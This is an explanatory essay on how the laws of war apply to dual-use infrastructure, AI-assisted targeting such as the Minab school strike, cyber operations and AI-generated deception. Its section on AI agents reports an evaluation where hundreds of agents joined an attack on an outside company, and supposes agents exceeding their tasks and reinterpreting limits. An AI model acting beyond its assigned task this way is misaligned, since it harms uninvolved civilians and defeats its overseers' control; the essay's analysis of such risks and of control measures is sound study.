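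The law has no separate category for dual-use objects, so a power station that supplies both homes and an air base is either a military objective or a civilian object. According to the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, quoted by The Intercept (2026), the dominant view is that an effective military contribution can make "the entire physical object" a military objective. On this view, a small share of military use can expose a large, mainly civilian facility to attack.

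Two duties still limit the attack. If the attacker can hit the part that serves the enemy without hitting the rest, the duty to minimise civilian harm generally requires it to do so. The attacker must also weigh the harm to civilians who depend on the facility's civilian service. Lawyers disagree about whether losing that service counts as harm in itself, but even those who say it does not would count the death of a civilian patient when the power fails.

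The United States defines military objectives more broadly. The Pentagon's law of war manual includes objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil exports that pay for its forces. American aircraft bombed Islamic State's oil trade on that basis. A humane argument for this is that destroying an empty oil tanker may weaken an enemy with fewer deaths than fighting the soldiers the oil money would have paid.

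Critics, including the ICRC, answer that the treaty refers to "military action", and that the link between a barrel of oil and an attack is too remote. Almost every business that pays tax sustains a war in this sense. Ukraine's 2025 campaign against Russian oil shows how the two readings differ. A refinery that makes diesel for tanks counts as a military objective under the ordinary test, but a port that only earns money from exports counts as one only under the American test.

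America's enemies can also use the broad reading. Iran has fired at its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions to inflict economic pain, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). An Iranian lawyer could cite the Pentagon's manual to defend the strikes on oil exports if those exports were funding the war against Iran. The same argument seems to extend to hotels.

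### Harm that arrives later

The proportionality rule also covers harm beyond the blast itself. When American-led bombing destroyed much of Iraq's power grid in 1991, water and sewage plants stopped working and disease spread. Planners have known since then that attacking a power grid can have these effects.

States differ over how far along such a chain of effects they have to look. The ICRC would count all reasonably foreseeable deaths, injuries and damage. The Pentagon's manual excludes "remote" harms but includes patients who die soon after an attack because a connected hospital has lost power. The dispute is therefore about slower harm, such as a cholera outbreak a month later. In a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in towns, the United States and more than 80 other states promised to consider indirect effects that they can reasonably foresee, which weakens the case for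 ignoring such an outbreak. Neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon counts inconvenience, such as losing television for an evening.

The International Criminal Court has begun to treat the loss of power as serious harm. In 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military and defence officials over strikes on Ukraine's grid. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, even where a power installation was a military objective. No trial has tested that finding, and Russia says it attacks energy sites that supply Ukraine's armed forces and arms industry. The strikes continued after the warrants, and one in October 2025 cut power to much of eastern Kyiv and disrupted its water supply.

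### A substation that feeds a radar

Suppose a substation sends 5 per cent of its power to an air-defence radar and the rest to a hospital and a town's water pumps, which have backup power for twelve hours. An air force wants the radar off during a four-hour raid.

The first question is whether special protection applies. The substation is not itself a hospital or a waterworks, but if the town's only water supply depends on it, a long outage could force people to leave, and Article 54 may prohibit the attack on that ground alone.

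The 5 per cent does not settle the second question, because the law sets no minimum share. Electricity for a radar that guides missiles can be an effective contribution to military action even if a bakery uses more. The military advantage is more doubtful, because military radars often have their own generators. If this one has fuel for three days, cutting its mains supply will not help tonight's raid.

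But suppose the generator is broken. Only the line to the radar and its switches serve the military, so the planner should consider those before the main transformer. In this invented case, the transformer takes ten days to replace, and two people die each day once the backup runs out.

| Way of attacking | Radar off | Hospital and pumps without power | Expected deaths from the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
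| Destroy the main transformer | 10 days | 9.5 days | 19 |
| Disable the whole substation briefly | 8 hours | None, if the backup works | 0 |
| Cut the radar's own line | 2 days | None | 0 |
| Destroy the radar | Permanently | None | 0 |

The raid lasts four hours, so the air force gains nothing it needs by destroying the transformer, and Article 57 prohibits doing so if any of the other three options is feasible. The estimate of 19 deaths depends far more on the repair time than on the 5 per cent. If sanctions or a shortage delay the new transformer for 90 days, the same calculation gives 179 deaths, though in practice doctors would move patients and engineers would find generators.

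The stated backup time may also be wrong. If the hospital's generator fails to start, the expected number of deaths from an eight-hour outage is about 0.7. A planner who has only a document stating "twelve hours" should find out when anyone last tested the generator and whether fuel trucks can still reach it.

### What AI changes

An image classifier can recognise a substation from its transformers and fences, but it cannot determine where the electricity goes. Similarly, if a former barracks keeps its walls and roof after becoming a school, software that recognises shapes will still classify it as a barracks. The building's legal status depends on its use, which people usually have to establish from other evidence, such as records, local contacts or repeated images that show who comes and goes.

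Armed forces keep no-strike lists, which give the locations of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other sites that planners must avoid. Software can compare thousands of proposed targets with such a list in seconds, but it can miss a protected site if the list is out of date. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

Old records do more damage as target lists grow. If one in 200 military sites becomes civilian each year, about 49 of 1,000 targets that analysts last examined ten years ago will now be civilian, compared with five of 1,000 examined last year. A faster computer would not reduce either number, but a rule that blocks any target without a recent image would reduce both, provided someone also looked at the image.

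Network software raises a different problem. It models a power grid as points and lines, removes each point in turn and calculates which loss does the most damage. If its users tell it to maximise lost power, it will tend to choose a point that blacks out a city. If they tell it to switch off one radar with the least effect on everyone else, the same software may choose a small line outside town. A legal adviser should therefore find out what the users told it to maximise. Once a force has such a model, it will also struggle to claim that it could not foresee the failure of the water pumps. (Attackers can also disable a grid by code, without dropping anything on it.)

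### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had reported 168, but a local prosecutor later lowered the count to 156. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible.

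The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, it gained a fence, three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record still listed it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly used that record to prepare the strike.

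An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems "didn't talk to each other", according to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", and asked how that could happen and when the Pentagon would publish its report (Kaine, 2026).

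A school in use fails both parts of the military-objective test. American doctrine allows for reasonable, good-faith mistakes, but this strike is hard to count as one because the target could not move, planners had years to examine it, and its playground was visible in commercial satellite images. Just Security finds the use of such old data difficult to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached a similar conclusion within two weeks of the strike.

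Accounts of AI's role in the Minab school strike have changed. In March, former officials told Semafor that people had supplied outdated data (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Reviewers who did not compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the record. In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, which EconoTimes summarised in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to that summary, the Maven Smart System recommended the site as a target, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

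No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that relays Bloomberg's findings under an overstated headline. The article also reports that some staff expected Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its flaws, but it later added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target.

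The wrong label predated Maven's use in this war, so AI did not create the error. According to Bloomberg, AI carried the error into an approved list so fast that people had less chance to catch it. A slower process might also have failed, since analysts had already revalidated the site for years. But software can easily compare two dated images, and commanders who now have Palantir's new function will find it hard to argue that such a check is not feasible. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

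The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but press accounts differ on which war crime. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes quotes a finding of attacking a civilian object.

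### Data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's updates in Capacity. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the centres supported American military and intelligence networks. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attacks impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region and one in Bahrain. Cloud companies divide regions into zones so that customers' services can keep running if one zone is lost, but this protection fails when several go down together.

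Banks, businesses and consumers across the region lost services. Amazon's centres in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some customers lost their data permanently. American and Israeli forces reportedly struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one with alleged links to the Revolutionary Guard, according to the digital rights group SMEX.

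Militaries do use commercial data centres. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Amazon hosts Maven and that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on a public cloud. Fortune (2026) adds that Pentagon networks use the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. But the test for a military objective applies to each particular building, and nobody has publicly shown that Maven or any similar system ran in the ones Iran hit. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that a centre supporting AI-enabled targeting could be a military objective, but does not conclude that these strikes were lawful. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI told Euronews (2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls Iran's attacks likely war crimes, but finds too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran.

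The test is harder to apply to data centres than to power stations. A substation will probably feed the same radar tomorrow, but an operator can move a targeting program to another continent within minutes, and an attacker may not notice. This makes verification harder and weakens the case for a definite military advantage. If the program restarts elsewhere while a local clinic loses its records, the strike has harmed the clinic and barely affected the army.

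A data centre's contribution to military action also depends on what it is being used for. A centre that runs a model during targeting contributes directly, while one that stores an army's payroll contributes much less. A centre that trained the model last year but now serves only civilian customers contributes nothing today, because copies of the model run elsewhere and past use does not count. If the centre is about to train the army's next model, an attacker could argue that its purpose is military, but the military advantage of attacking it might be months away and therefore hard to call definite.

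Карташов reports that in July the Revolutionary Guard said it had hit Amazon's Bahrain hub again, with several missiles, in response to American attacks on construction sites and civilian areas. Retaliation does not turn a civilian object into a military objective. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, but Iran has not ratified the Protocol, and states dispute how far customary law contains the same ban.

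### Proposals to shield infrastructure

The simplest proposal is to keep military and civilian systems apart. Article 58 of the Protocol already requires its parties, as far as feasible, to protect civilian objects under their control from the dangers of military operations. In 2023 an advisory board convened by the ICRC extended this idea to digital systems, urging states to separate military data and communications from civilian ones where they can. Separate systems would be more expensive for armies and somewhat less resilient, since a shared cloud is cheap and hard to knock out. Separation would also give the enemy a clearer target, though that is largely its purpose. If a government fails to separate the systems, an attacker must still take every precaution required to protect civilians.

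Some states have tried to put whole classes of infrastructure off limits. In March 2025 the United States brokered a 30-day halt to Russian and Ukrainian strikes on energy sites, and each side soon accused the other of breaking it. Compliance with such a truce is easier to monitor than compliance with the proportionality rule, because an observer only has to establish whether someone hit a power station. But the truce requires both sides to spare targets they could lawfully attack, so it tends to last only while both gain from it. In 2024 the ICRC and six states, including China and France, began a longer effort to strengthen respect for the law of war, and one of its working groups deals with civilian infrastructure.

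The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would stop machines from selecting power stations, bridges or commercial data centres on their own. A person could still order an attack, as people apparently did in Minab. Keeping schools off target lists depends on connecting databases, dating every record and giving someone enough time to check.

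## Applying the rules to AI in cyber operations

An air force that wants an enemy substation off for four hours may be able to do it with code and leave the transformers intact. Civilians usually suffer less from this than from a bomb, but governments agree far less about which rules of IHL apply. To judge a cyber operation, whether people or AI agents carry it out, ask these questions in order:

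1. Is it part of an armed conflict?
2. Is it an "attack" as IHL defines the word?
3. Is the target a military objective?
4. Can the operator limit how far it spreads?
5. Who can stop it?

IHL leaves peacetime hacking to other law, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Once an armed conflict exists, IHL applies however the parties describe the situation, as Brazil told a UN meeting in July 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Civilian hackers who take part must obey it too, according to the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026). (ICT, information and communications technology, is the UN's term for computers and networks.)

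The meaning of "attack" causes the most trouble, because proportionality and most of the precautions apply only to attacks.

### When switching something off is an attack

Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence, and lawyers judge whether a cyber operation is violent by its results. Malware that sets a generator on fire is therefore an attack. But few known cyber operations have caused physical harm, according to *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a UNIDIR study by Biggio and Kastelic (2026). Far more have cost money or stopped a service from working.

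The best-known expert text is the *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, which an international group of lawyers wrote under Michael Schmitt at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre. It is not official NATO policy. The manual treats a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the group thought that loss of function counted as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts. They disagreed about whether having to reinstall the operating system was enough.

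The ICRC goes further. In its view, an operation that disables its target is an attack, whether the attacker uses explosives or code.

Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention "attack" in their published positions on cyber operations. Six lean towards requiring physical harm: Australia, Czechia, Denmark, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Twelve lean towards the ICRC's wider view, including Austria, Colombia, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan and Pakistan. The other six take no side. The table applies the two readings to some typical operations.

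| Operation in wartime | If only physical harm counts | If loss of function counts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a fire in a data centre | Attack | Attack |
| Cutting a military airfield's power so that an aircraft is likely to crash | Attack | Attack |
| Blacking out a town until hospital patients are likely to die | Attack | Attack |
| Locking a bank's records for a week | Not an attack | Attack, at least for Costa Rica |
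| Copying an army's files | Not an attack | Not an attack |

The airfield example comes from Israel itself. Israel accepts that loss of function matters if it is part of a chain of events that leads to physical damage, so even the narrow reading covers some blackouts.

Israel argues that "attack" has always meant physical violence. A practical argument also supports this reading. Suppose an army wants to turn off a town's street lights for ten minutes so that its troops can cross a bridge unseen. If every loss of function is an attack, this would be an attack on a civilian object unless the lights were a military objective. The army might instead cross behind an artillery barrage, which could be lawful and much worse for the town.

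Supporters of the wider reading of "attack" point to the harm cyber operations already cause in wars. The ICRC has seen them cut power to hundreds of thousands of people and disrupt banks, transport and water supplies. A bomb that destroyed an empty substation would count as an attack even if nobody was hurt, so supporters argue that code that cuts power for just as long should fall under the same rules.

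France's version is the broadest, since it covers equipment that stops providing its service, even if the loss is temporary and reversible. Pakistan concentrates on the data that critical infrastructure needs to work. Pakistan's approach comes closer to a rule an officer could use, because it distinguishes a week without electricity from ten minutes without street lights. However, states have not agreed on a list of critical infrastructure.

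### Whether data is an object

The rules on attack protect civilian "objects", so whether they prohibit deleting a country's tax records depends on whether data counts as an object. Only 11 states have published a view on this. Seven say it does, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany. Israel and Denmark say it does not, and two states want further study.

Most of the Tallinn experts agreed with Israel and Denmark. They relied on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something visible and tangible. The ICRC now says that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical files, bank accounts and election records, would create "an important protection gap". Burning a paper archive of land titles destroys a civilian object, but on the narrow reading, erasing the same archive from a server does not.

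Israel told the July meeting that rules made for the physical world should not automatically apply to data, because data has no meaningful physical form, can cross several jurisdictions in an instant and is mostly stored on private companies' equipment. These are good reasons to be careful with rules that depend on location, but weaker reasons to let an army erase hospital records. Denmark accepts that an operation against data can still be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things.

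Biggio and Kastelic illustrate the difference with two hypothetical data centres that share a power grid. One runs an army's weapon simulations and the other stores social security records. Malware in the grid's control system is expected to start fires in both. This is an attack under either reading. But a commander on the narrow reading weighs only the damage to buildings and machines against the military advantage, while one who treats data as an object must also weigh the lost records. If the malware erases data without starting a fire, it is not an attack under the narrow reading.

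Treating data as an object also means that data can be a lawful target. The simulation files could be a military objective. If deleting them would bring much the same advantage as destroying the building, Article 57 may require the attacker to delete them instead.

### What protects civilians below the threshold

If a government that holds the narrow view locked the records of every bank in an enemy country for a week, without foreseeable injury or physical damage, the duty of constant care would still apply. But that duty has no equivalent of the word "excessive", so it is hard to say how much disruption is too much.

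Article 48 may give banks more protection, because it requires the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives, and a civilian bank is not one. Biggio and Kastelic say that this rule covers operations short of an attack, but in discussing the data-centre case they mention only constant care and special protections. Lawyers who favour the narrow reading reply that "operations" here means violent ones. The plain wording favours the banks, but a government that locked their records could defend itself with the narrow reading.

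Hospitals and water supplies have firmer protection, because the special rules on them apply to code as well as to bombs.

The broadest political support for such limits came in October 2024, when the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together all states, adopted a resolution on cyber activities in armed conflict. The resolution affirms that IHL protects civilians "against the risks arising from ICT activities" (quoted in the ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs*, 2026). According to the ICRC casebook, it also calls on parties to protect infrastructure that serves several countries, including undersea cables, and to respect humanitarian work that depends on computers. The resolution is not binding and asks for protection "consistent with" each party's legal obligations, so both sides of the dispute about attacks could accept it.

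Banks, tax offices, bus companies and food distributors have the least certain protection. An officer who takes the duty of constant care seriously would at least find out who depends on a network before disabling it, and would choose a reversible effect.

### What the UN talks have produced

The UN discusses cyber operations separately from autonomous weapons. A working group on cyber issues, open to all member states, met from 2021 and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. The report reaffirmed that international law applies to cyberspace, but negotiators dropped explicit language on applying IHL, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. At most, the report acknowledges that more states have published views on the subject.

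The day before the adoption, Cuba asked to delete references to IHL because states had not reached consensus on them. Russia wanted to exclude even "hints" of the idea, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). The EU protested that four years of work could not be lost. The United States objected to putting minority proposals on an equal footing with consensus documents. It also refused to accept a permanent group on international law, because it feared that some states would use the group to push for new binding obligations. The successor body therefore has no group devoted to the legal questions.

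The complaints resumed in July 2026 at the first full session of that successor, a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, called the loss of the IHL language "especially regrettable". Cuba answered that applying IHL automatically would be a step towards militarising cyberspace. China asked for "greater prudence" and pointed to technology companies that take part in conflicts. Russia said existing rules cannot apply automatically and in full because of the technology's unusual features. Brazil gave the best reply to Cuba, arguing that if recognising limits on cyber warfare made it legitimate, the law of war would make every war legitimate.

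Russia, which opposes further restrictions on autonomous weapons, proposes a new convention for cyberspace. Ireland, Ukraine and South Korea prefer to work out how existing law applies. Brazil considers this compatible with adding specific rules later.

Deleting a sentence from a UN report does not change anyone's obligations under treaties or customary law, but it leaves lawyers without a text that every government has accepted. National statements only partly fill that gap. Ireland and Estonia say that over 100 states have now published positions, counting those covered by the common positions of the African Union and the EU. However, only 18 states have taken a position on what counts as an attack, and only nine have done so on data.

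The working group's report covers AI only briefly. It calls for AI systems and their training data to be safe and secure, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, but it contains no rule on using AI in cyber operations. Discussion in the Global Mechanism has so far consisted of statements by individual delegations. The EU said in a statement published by its diplomatic service (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026) that AI models now exploit newly discovered software flaws almost at once. Pakistan spoke of "AI-accelerated cyber warfare", according to the UN transcript of the debate on threats.

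The ICRC asked states at the meeting to consider whether existing law gives enough protection against "increasingly autonomous" cyber capabilities or whether additional limits are needed. The mechanism's two thematic groups could take this up at the meetings that UNODA lists for 7 to 11 December 2026, although neither group has a mandate specifically for AI.

### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a model that can plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools. The ICRC says some AI tools can already perform complex tasks at every stage of a cyber operation, from exploring a network and finding a flaw to exploiting it and causing the intended effect. State operators and civilian hackers are adopting these tools.

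The most obvious change AI brings to cyber operations is speed. An agent that takes five seconds to disable a machine and reports every ten minutes can disable 120 machines between reports. Even a supervisor who reads every report carefully will learn of a mistake too late to prevent most of the damage.

Agents can also work on many targets at once, and a single flaw in widely used software gives them access to all of its users. Biggio and Kastelic note that malware spreading uncontrollably through military and civilian data would be indiscriminate on the wider reading. An agent can be more selective than such malware because it can examine each machine before acting. But if it checks the wrong feature, it will make the same mistake on every machine.

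Agents may do things outside their assigned task, and this is the hardest change to plan for. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined an attack on an outside company. In war, even a reasonable-looking instruction can lead an agent to act outside its task. An agent told to "keep the depot from sending out fuel" might disable the depot's server, then its backup, and then the systems of the civilian haulage firm that owns the lorries.

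An AI agent can escalate a conflict if it strays into a network that handles an enemy's nuclear warnings, because the enemy has no way of knowing that nobody sent it there.

### Carrying the control measures over to code

Most cyber agents fall outside the 2026 elements because disabling a server is not deadly, though an agent that can open a dam's gates is a debatable case. A commander can still apply the measures on human control, most of which have a software equivalent.

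| Measure | Counterpart for a cyber agent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | An officer authorises the operation | The officer may not know who else uses the network |
| Type of target | A list of particular machines | A software version also describes civilian machines |
| Area | A list of permitted network addresses | Cloud customers share addresses, which can change hands |
| Duration | Passwords and software that expire | Copies and hidden access points may remain |
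| Number of engagements | One machine per authorisation | One machine may serve thousands of people |
| No change of parameters | No new networks, passwords or methods without approval | The agent may fail when conditions change |
| Deactivation | A stop command and a tested way to restore the target | The defender may cut the connection |

Limits on area are the hardest to apply to cyber operations. Confining a drone to an empty desert keeps it far from civilians, but neighboring machines in a network may belong to an army and a clinic. Restricting the agent to a list of machines works better, provided that the agent's own software cannot edit the list. A separate program should enforce the limits by blocking forbidden connections, because an agent that reinterprets its task may also reinterpret a written instruction.

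Supervision also makes the agent easier to detect, a problem familiar to drone crews. Each message it sends to its operators gives the defender another chance to find it, so they will want it to stay silent. Because exploration seldom needs to be stopped within seconds, the agent can explore first, report once, and wait for approval before it disables anything.

Unlike a drone strike, a cyber attack can sometimes be reversed. Operators can lock a server's files, keep the key, and unlock the files if the target turns out to be civilian. They need to test the key beforehand, and some harm, such as a missed medicine delivery, will remain even after the files are unlocked.

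### One depot and forty civilian machines

An army at war sends an AI agent to disable the server that schedules deliveries from an enemy fuel depot. Two days without it would delay an armoured brigade, so the server is a military objective. The agent finds that the server runs a supplier's stock-control software and is one of 41 customer machines on the supplier's network, all with the same security flaw. The other 40 are civilian, including six at food wholesalers and one in a hospital pharmacy.

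| Way of proceeding | Civilian machines disabled | If only physical harm counts | If loss of function counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all customers a faulty update | 40 | Violates the hospital's protection; an attack if patients are likely to suffer | Indiscriminate attack |
| Let the agent decide which machine is the depot's | 0.8 on average | Probably not an attack; constant care applies | Attack that requires precautions and a proportionality assessment |
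| Have a person confirm the depot's serial number first | 0 | Not an attack, and lawful | Lawful attack |

The 0.8 assumes that the agent has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking each civilian machine for one of the depot's. If those errors are independent, the chance of disabling at least one civilian machine is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 55 per cent. If the agent recognises the depot by its software, the errors are not independent, and it may disable all 40 civilian machines. At five seconds each, disabling them all takes three minutes and 20 seconds.

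Confirming the serial number takes a few minutes and hardly affects a two-day delay, so Article 57 requires it on the wider reading. A commander who follows the narrow reading and takes constant care should make the same choice, so the dispute about attacks makes little practical difference here.

The choice of reading matters if the depot's server can be reached only through a shared system that also runs the six food wholesalers. Disabling that system would also stop the wholesalers' deliveries for two days. On the wider reading, the commander has to decide whether this harm is excessive compared with delaying the brigade, and look for another way in. On the narrow reading, the commander has to take constant care but need not make that comparison unless someone is likely to fall ill from hunger. On either reading, a person should decide whether to disable the shared system, because the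 agent's instructions covered only the depot's server.

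## Applying the rules to AI in information operations

Instead of disabling the depot's server, the army could clone the voice of the enemy's supply officer and use it to send the fuel lorries to the wrong town. This would be lawful because Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule, and gives misinformation as an example. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* counts bogus orders in the enemy commander's name as permissible ruses, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars*.

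Most propaganda aimed at civilians is lawful too. *IHL and Information Operations during Armed Conflict* (2023), written by two ICRC lawyers for Articles of War, accepts that a party may try to influence civilians and even incite them to oppose the other side. It adds that IHL has no provision protecting "the truth". Proving that a video is an AI fake therefore does not prove a violation, because that also depends on what the video was for and whom it was likely to hurt.

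### Where deception becomes unlawful

Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to rely on a protection under IHL and then betraying that trust. Suppose a cloned voice announces over the radio that a platoon is surrendering, and the platoon shoots the soldiers who come to accept. Articles of War's *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* treats this as perfidy because the attack works only if the victims rely on the law. If the platoon uses the same recording to slip away, the ban does not apply because the platoon kills, injures or captures nobody. According to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a page from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), the Pentagon's manual suggests that feigning protected status to capture enemies may also be lawful.

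Article 38 prohibits misusing the red cross emblem, even if nobody is hurt. An army breaks this rule as soon as it sends an AI-made notice that carries the emblem and invites soldiers to a fake aid station.

An army can also deceive software. It might paint a lorry with a pattern that looks meaningless to people but makes an enemy drone classify the lorry as an ambulance. Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* asks whether deceiving an algorithm rather than a person can be perfidy. The better reading seems to be that it can. The enemy programmed the drone to spare ambulances because IHL protects them, so an army that uses the trick to kill is exploiting the enemy's respect for the law. The argument against is that a classifier has no beliefs to betray. The question matters because the pattern displays no emblem and may not violate Article 38.

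Article 51 bans threats meant chiefly to terrorise civilians, so an army would break it by using an AI model to call every household in a city and threaten to kill the children. An army may generally frighten enemy soldiers, but it may not threaten to kill those who surrender.

False alarms are harder to classify. On 1 November 2026 hackers broke into Ukraine's air-alert app, which more than 6.6 million people rely on. *In the Russia-Ukraine war, nothing Is sacred* (Averre, 2026) reports that a monitoring service counted 122 false alerts in seven minutes. Loudspeakers in the Lviv region also broadcast a false radiation warning. Hours later, a Russian emergency app warned of incoming nuclear warheads. Authorities in both countries confirmed the hacks, but *Fake warnings of nuclear attack* (Lister, Vlasova and Chernova, 2026) could not establish whether they were linked. Hackers do not need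 AI for this, though a model could tailor each alert to the user's street. The ICRC lawyers think that false air-raid alarms could be unlawful if the senders designed them to keep people in terror or drive them out. Nobody had publicly established who sent these alerts or why.

The parties also must not encourage violations of IHL. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied this rule to the United States, which had given Nicaraguan rebels a manual on psychological operations. Costa Rica's official position is that the rule covers digital platforms. A state that runs a network of AI personas urging a militia to shoot its prisoners would therefore breach the rule, at least where such killings are foreseeable. The Genocide Convention separately bans direct and public incitement to genocide, even if nobody acts on it.

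The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from "insults and public curiosity", whether the content is genuine or fake. Posting a genuine video of an interrogation is therefore often unlawful. If an army animates a captured pilot's photograph to make him weep and denounce his country, the fake humiliates him just as a genuine recording would. The protection does not apply to a wholly invented prisoner, because no real person is exposed. AI also makes genuine images more dangerous, because face recognition can be used to identify a prisoner from a blurry photograph and find his family.

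Parties must respect and protect medical and relief workers. They may criticise an aid organisation, and the ICRC lawyers say misconduct has to be called out. But if an army fabricates a recording of an aid worker passing coordinates to the enemy's artillery, it can expect attacks on the organisation's staff. The ICRC's *Harmful information* adds that propaganda to recruit children is unlawful, which would cover a chatbot that befriends a 14-year-old and asks him to photograph checkpoints.

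### A fake evacuation order

Suppose an army imitates the voice of an enemy town's mayor and tells 20,000 residents to leave tonight by the north road. The same recording could be lawful or unlawful, depending on the army's purpose.

| What the army wants | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Frighten the residents into leaving for good | Probably unlawful, if the message counts as a threat of violence |
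| Fill the road so that enemy reinforcements get stuck | Probably unlawful, because Article 51 restricts using civilians' movements to impede military operations |
| Send the residents towards its own guns | An attack on civilians once it fires |
| Make the garrison expect an attack elsewhere | Disputed, since it is a ruse against soldiers that uses civilians |
| Empty the town before a lawful attack, because residents would ignore an enemy's warning | Arguably lawful |

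The ban on terror seems to fit the first purpose best, but even there the army could argue that it made no threat, because the fake mayor is only warning the residents. A court would probably look at what the army meant the residents to fear, but the text of Article 51 does not settle whether such a warning counts as a threat. In every case, investigators would need the army's orders or its later movements to establish what it wanted.

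The last purpose is humane, but residents who discover the trick may later ignore the real mayor. An attacker who sends honest warnings faces a similar problem. In June 2025 Israel told millions of people in Tehran to evacuate, sometimes in the middle of the night and during a communications blackout. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) describes AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages that circulated at the same time, so people had to guess which warnings were real. An attacker who must give residents an effective warning and knows that forgeries are circulating should give them a way to verify the warning.

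### What the rules leave out

Most false content in war breaks none of these rules. An army may fake the capture of a village, invent an enemy mutiny, or make an enemy politician appear to call for peace. The rules on attacks seldom apply, because a video is not an act of violence. An exception might be telling refugees that a mined road is clear. That message could count as an attack if lawyers judge it by its expected results, as they do cyber operations.

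IHL also has no general rule against dismissing true evidence as fake. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts called it AI-generated, according to Rigot, but later checks showed that it was authentic. Because image generators exist, these accounts could cast doubt on a real photograph without anyone making a fake.

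### Synthetic media in Ukraine and Iran

The best-documented fakes of 2026 concern the front line in Ukraine. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, written for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, Bern (2026) reported that Russian sources increasingly used AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim ground that Russia had not taken. By November the institute had found 35 such videos, according to NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. In one, from Dobropillya, a flag is suddenly attached to its pole by the opposite edge. In another, an oversized soldier vanishes. The count probably misses the more convincing fakes, because analysts find the clumsy ones first.

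ISW's Daniel Mealie attributes the videos to individual combat units rather than a central programme, although Russia's defence ministry reposted several. Some units seem to be repeat offenders. Katola (2026) reports in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that a clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka credited the 3rd Army Corps, which ISW had already linked to suspected fakes.

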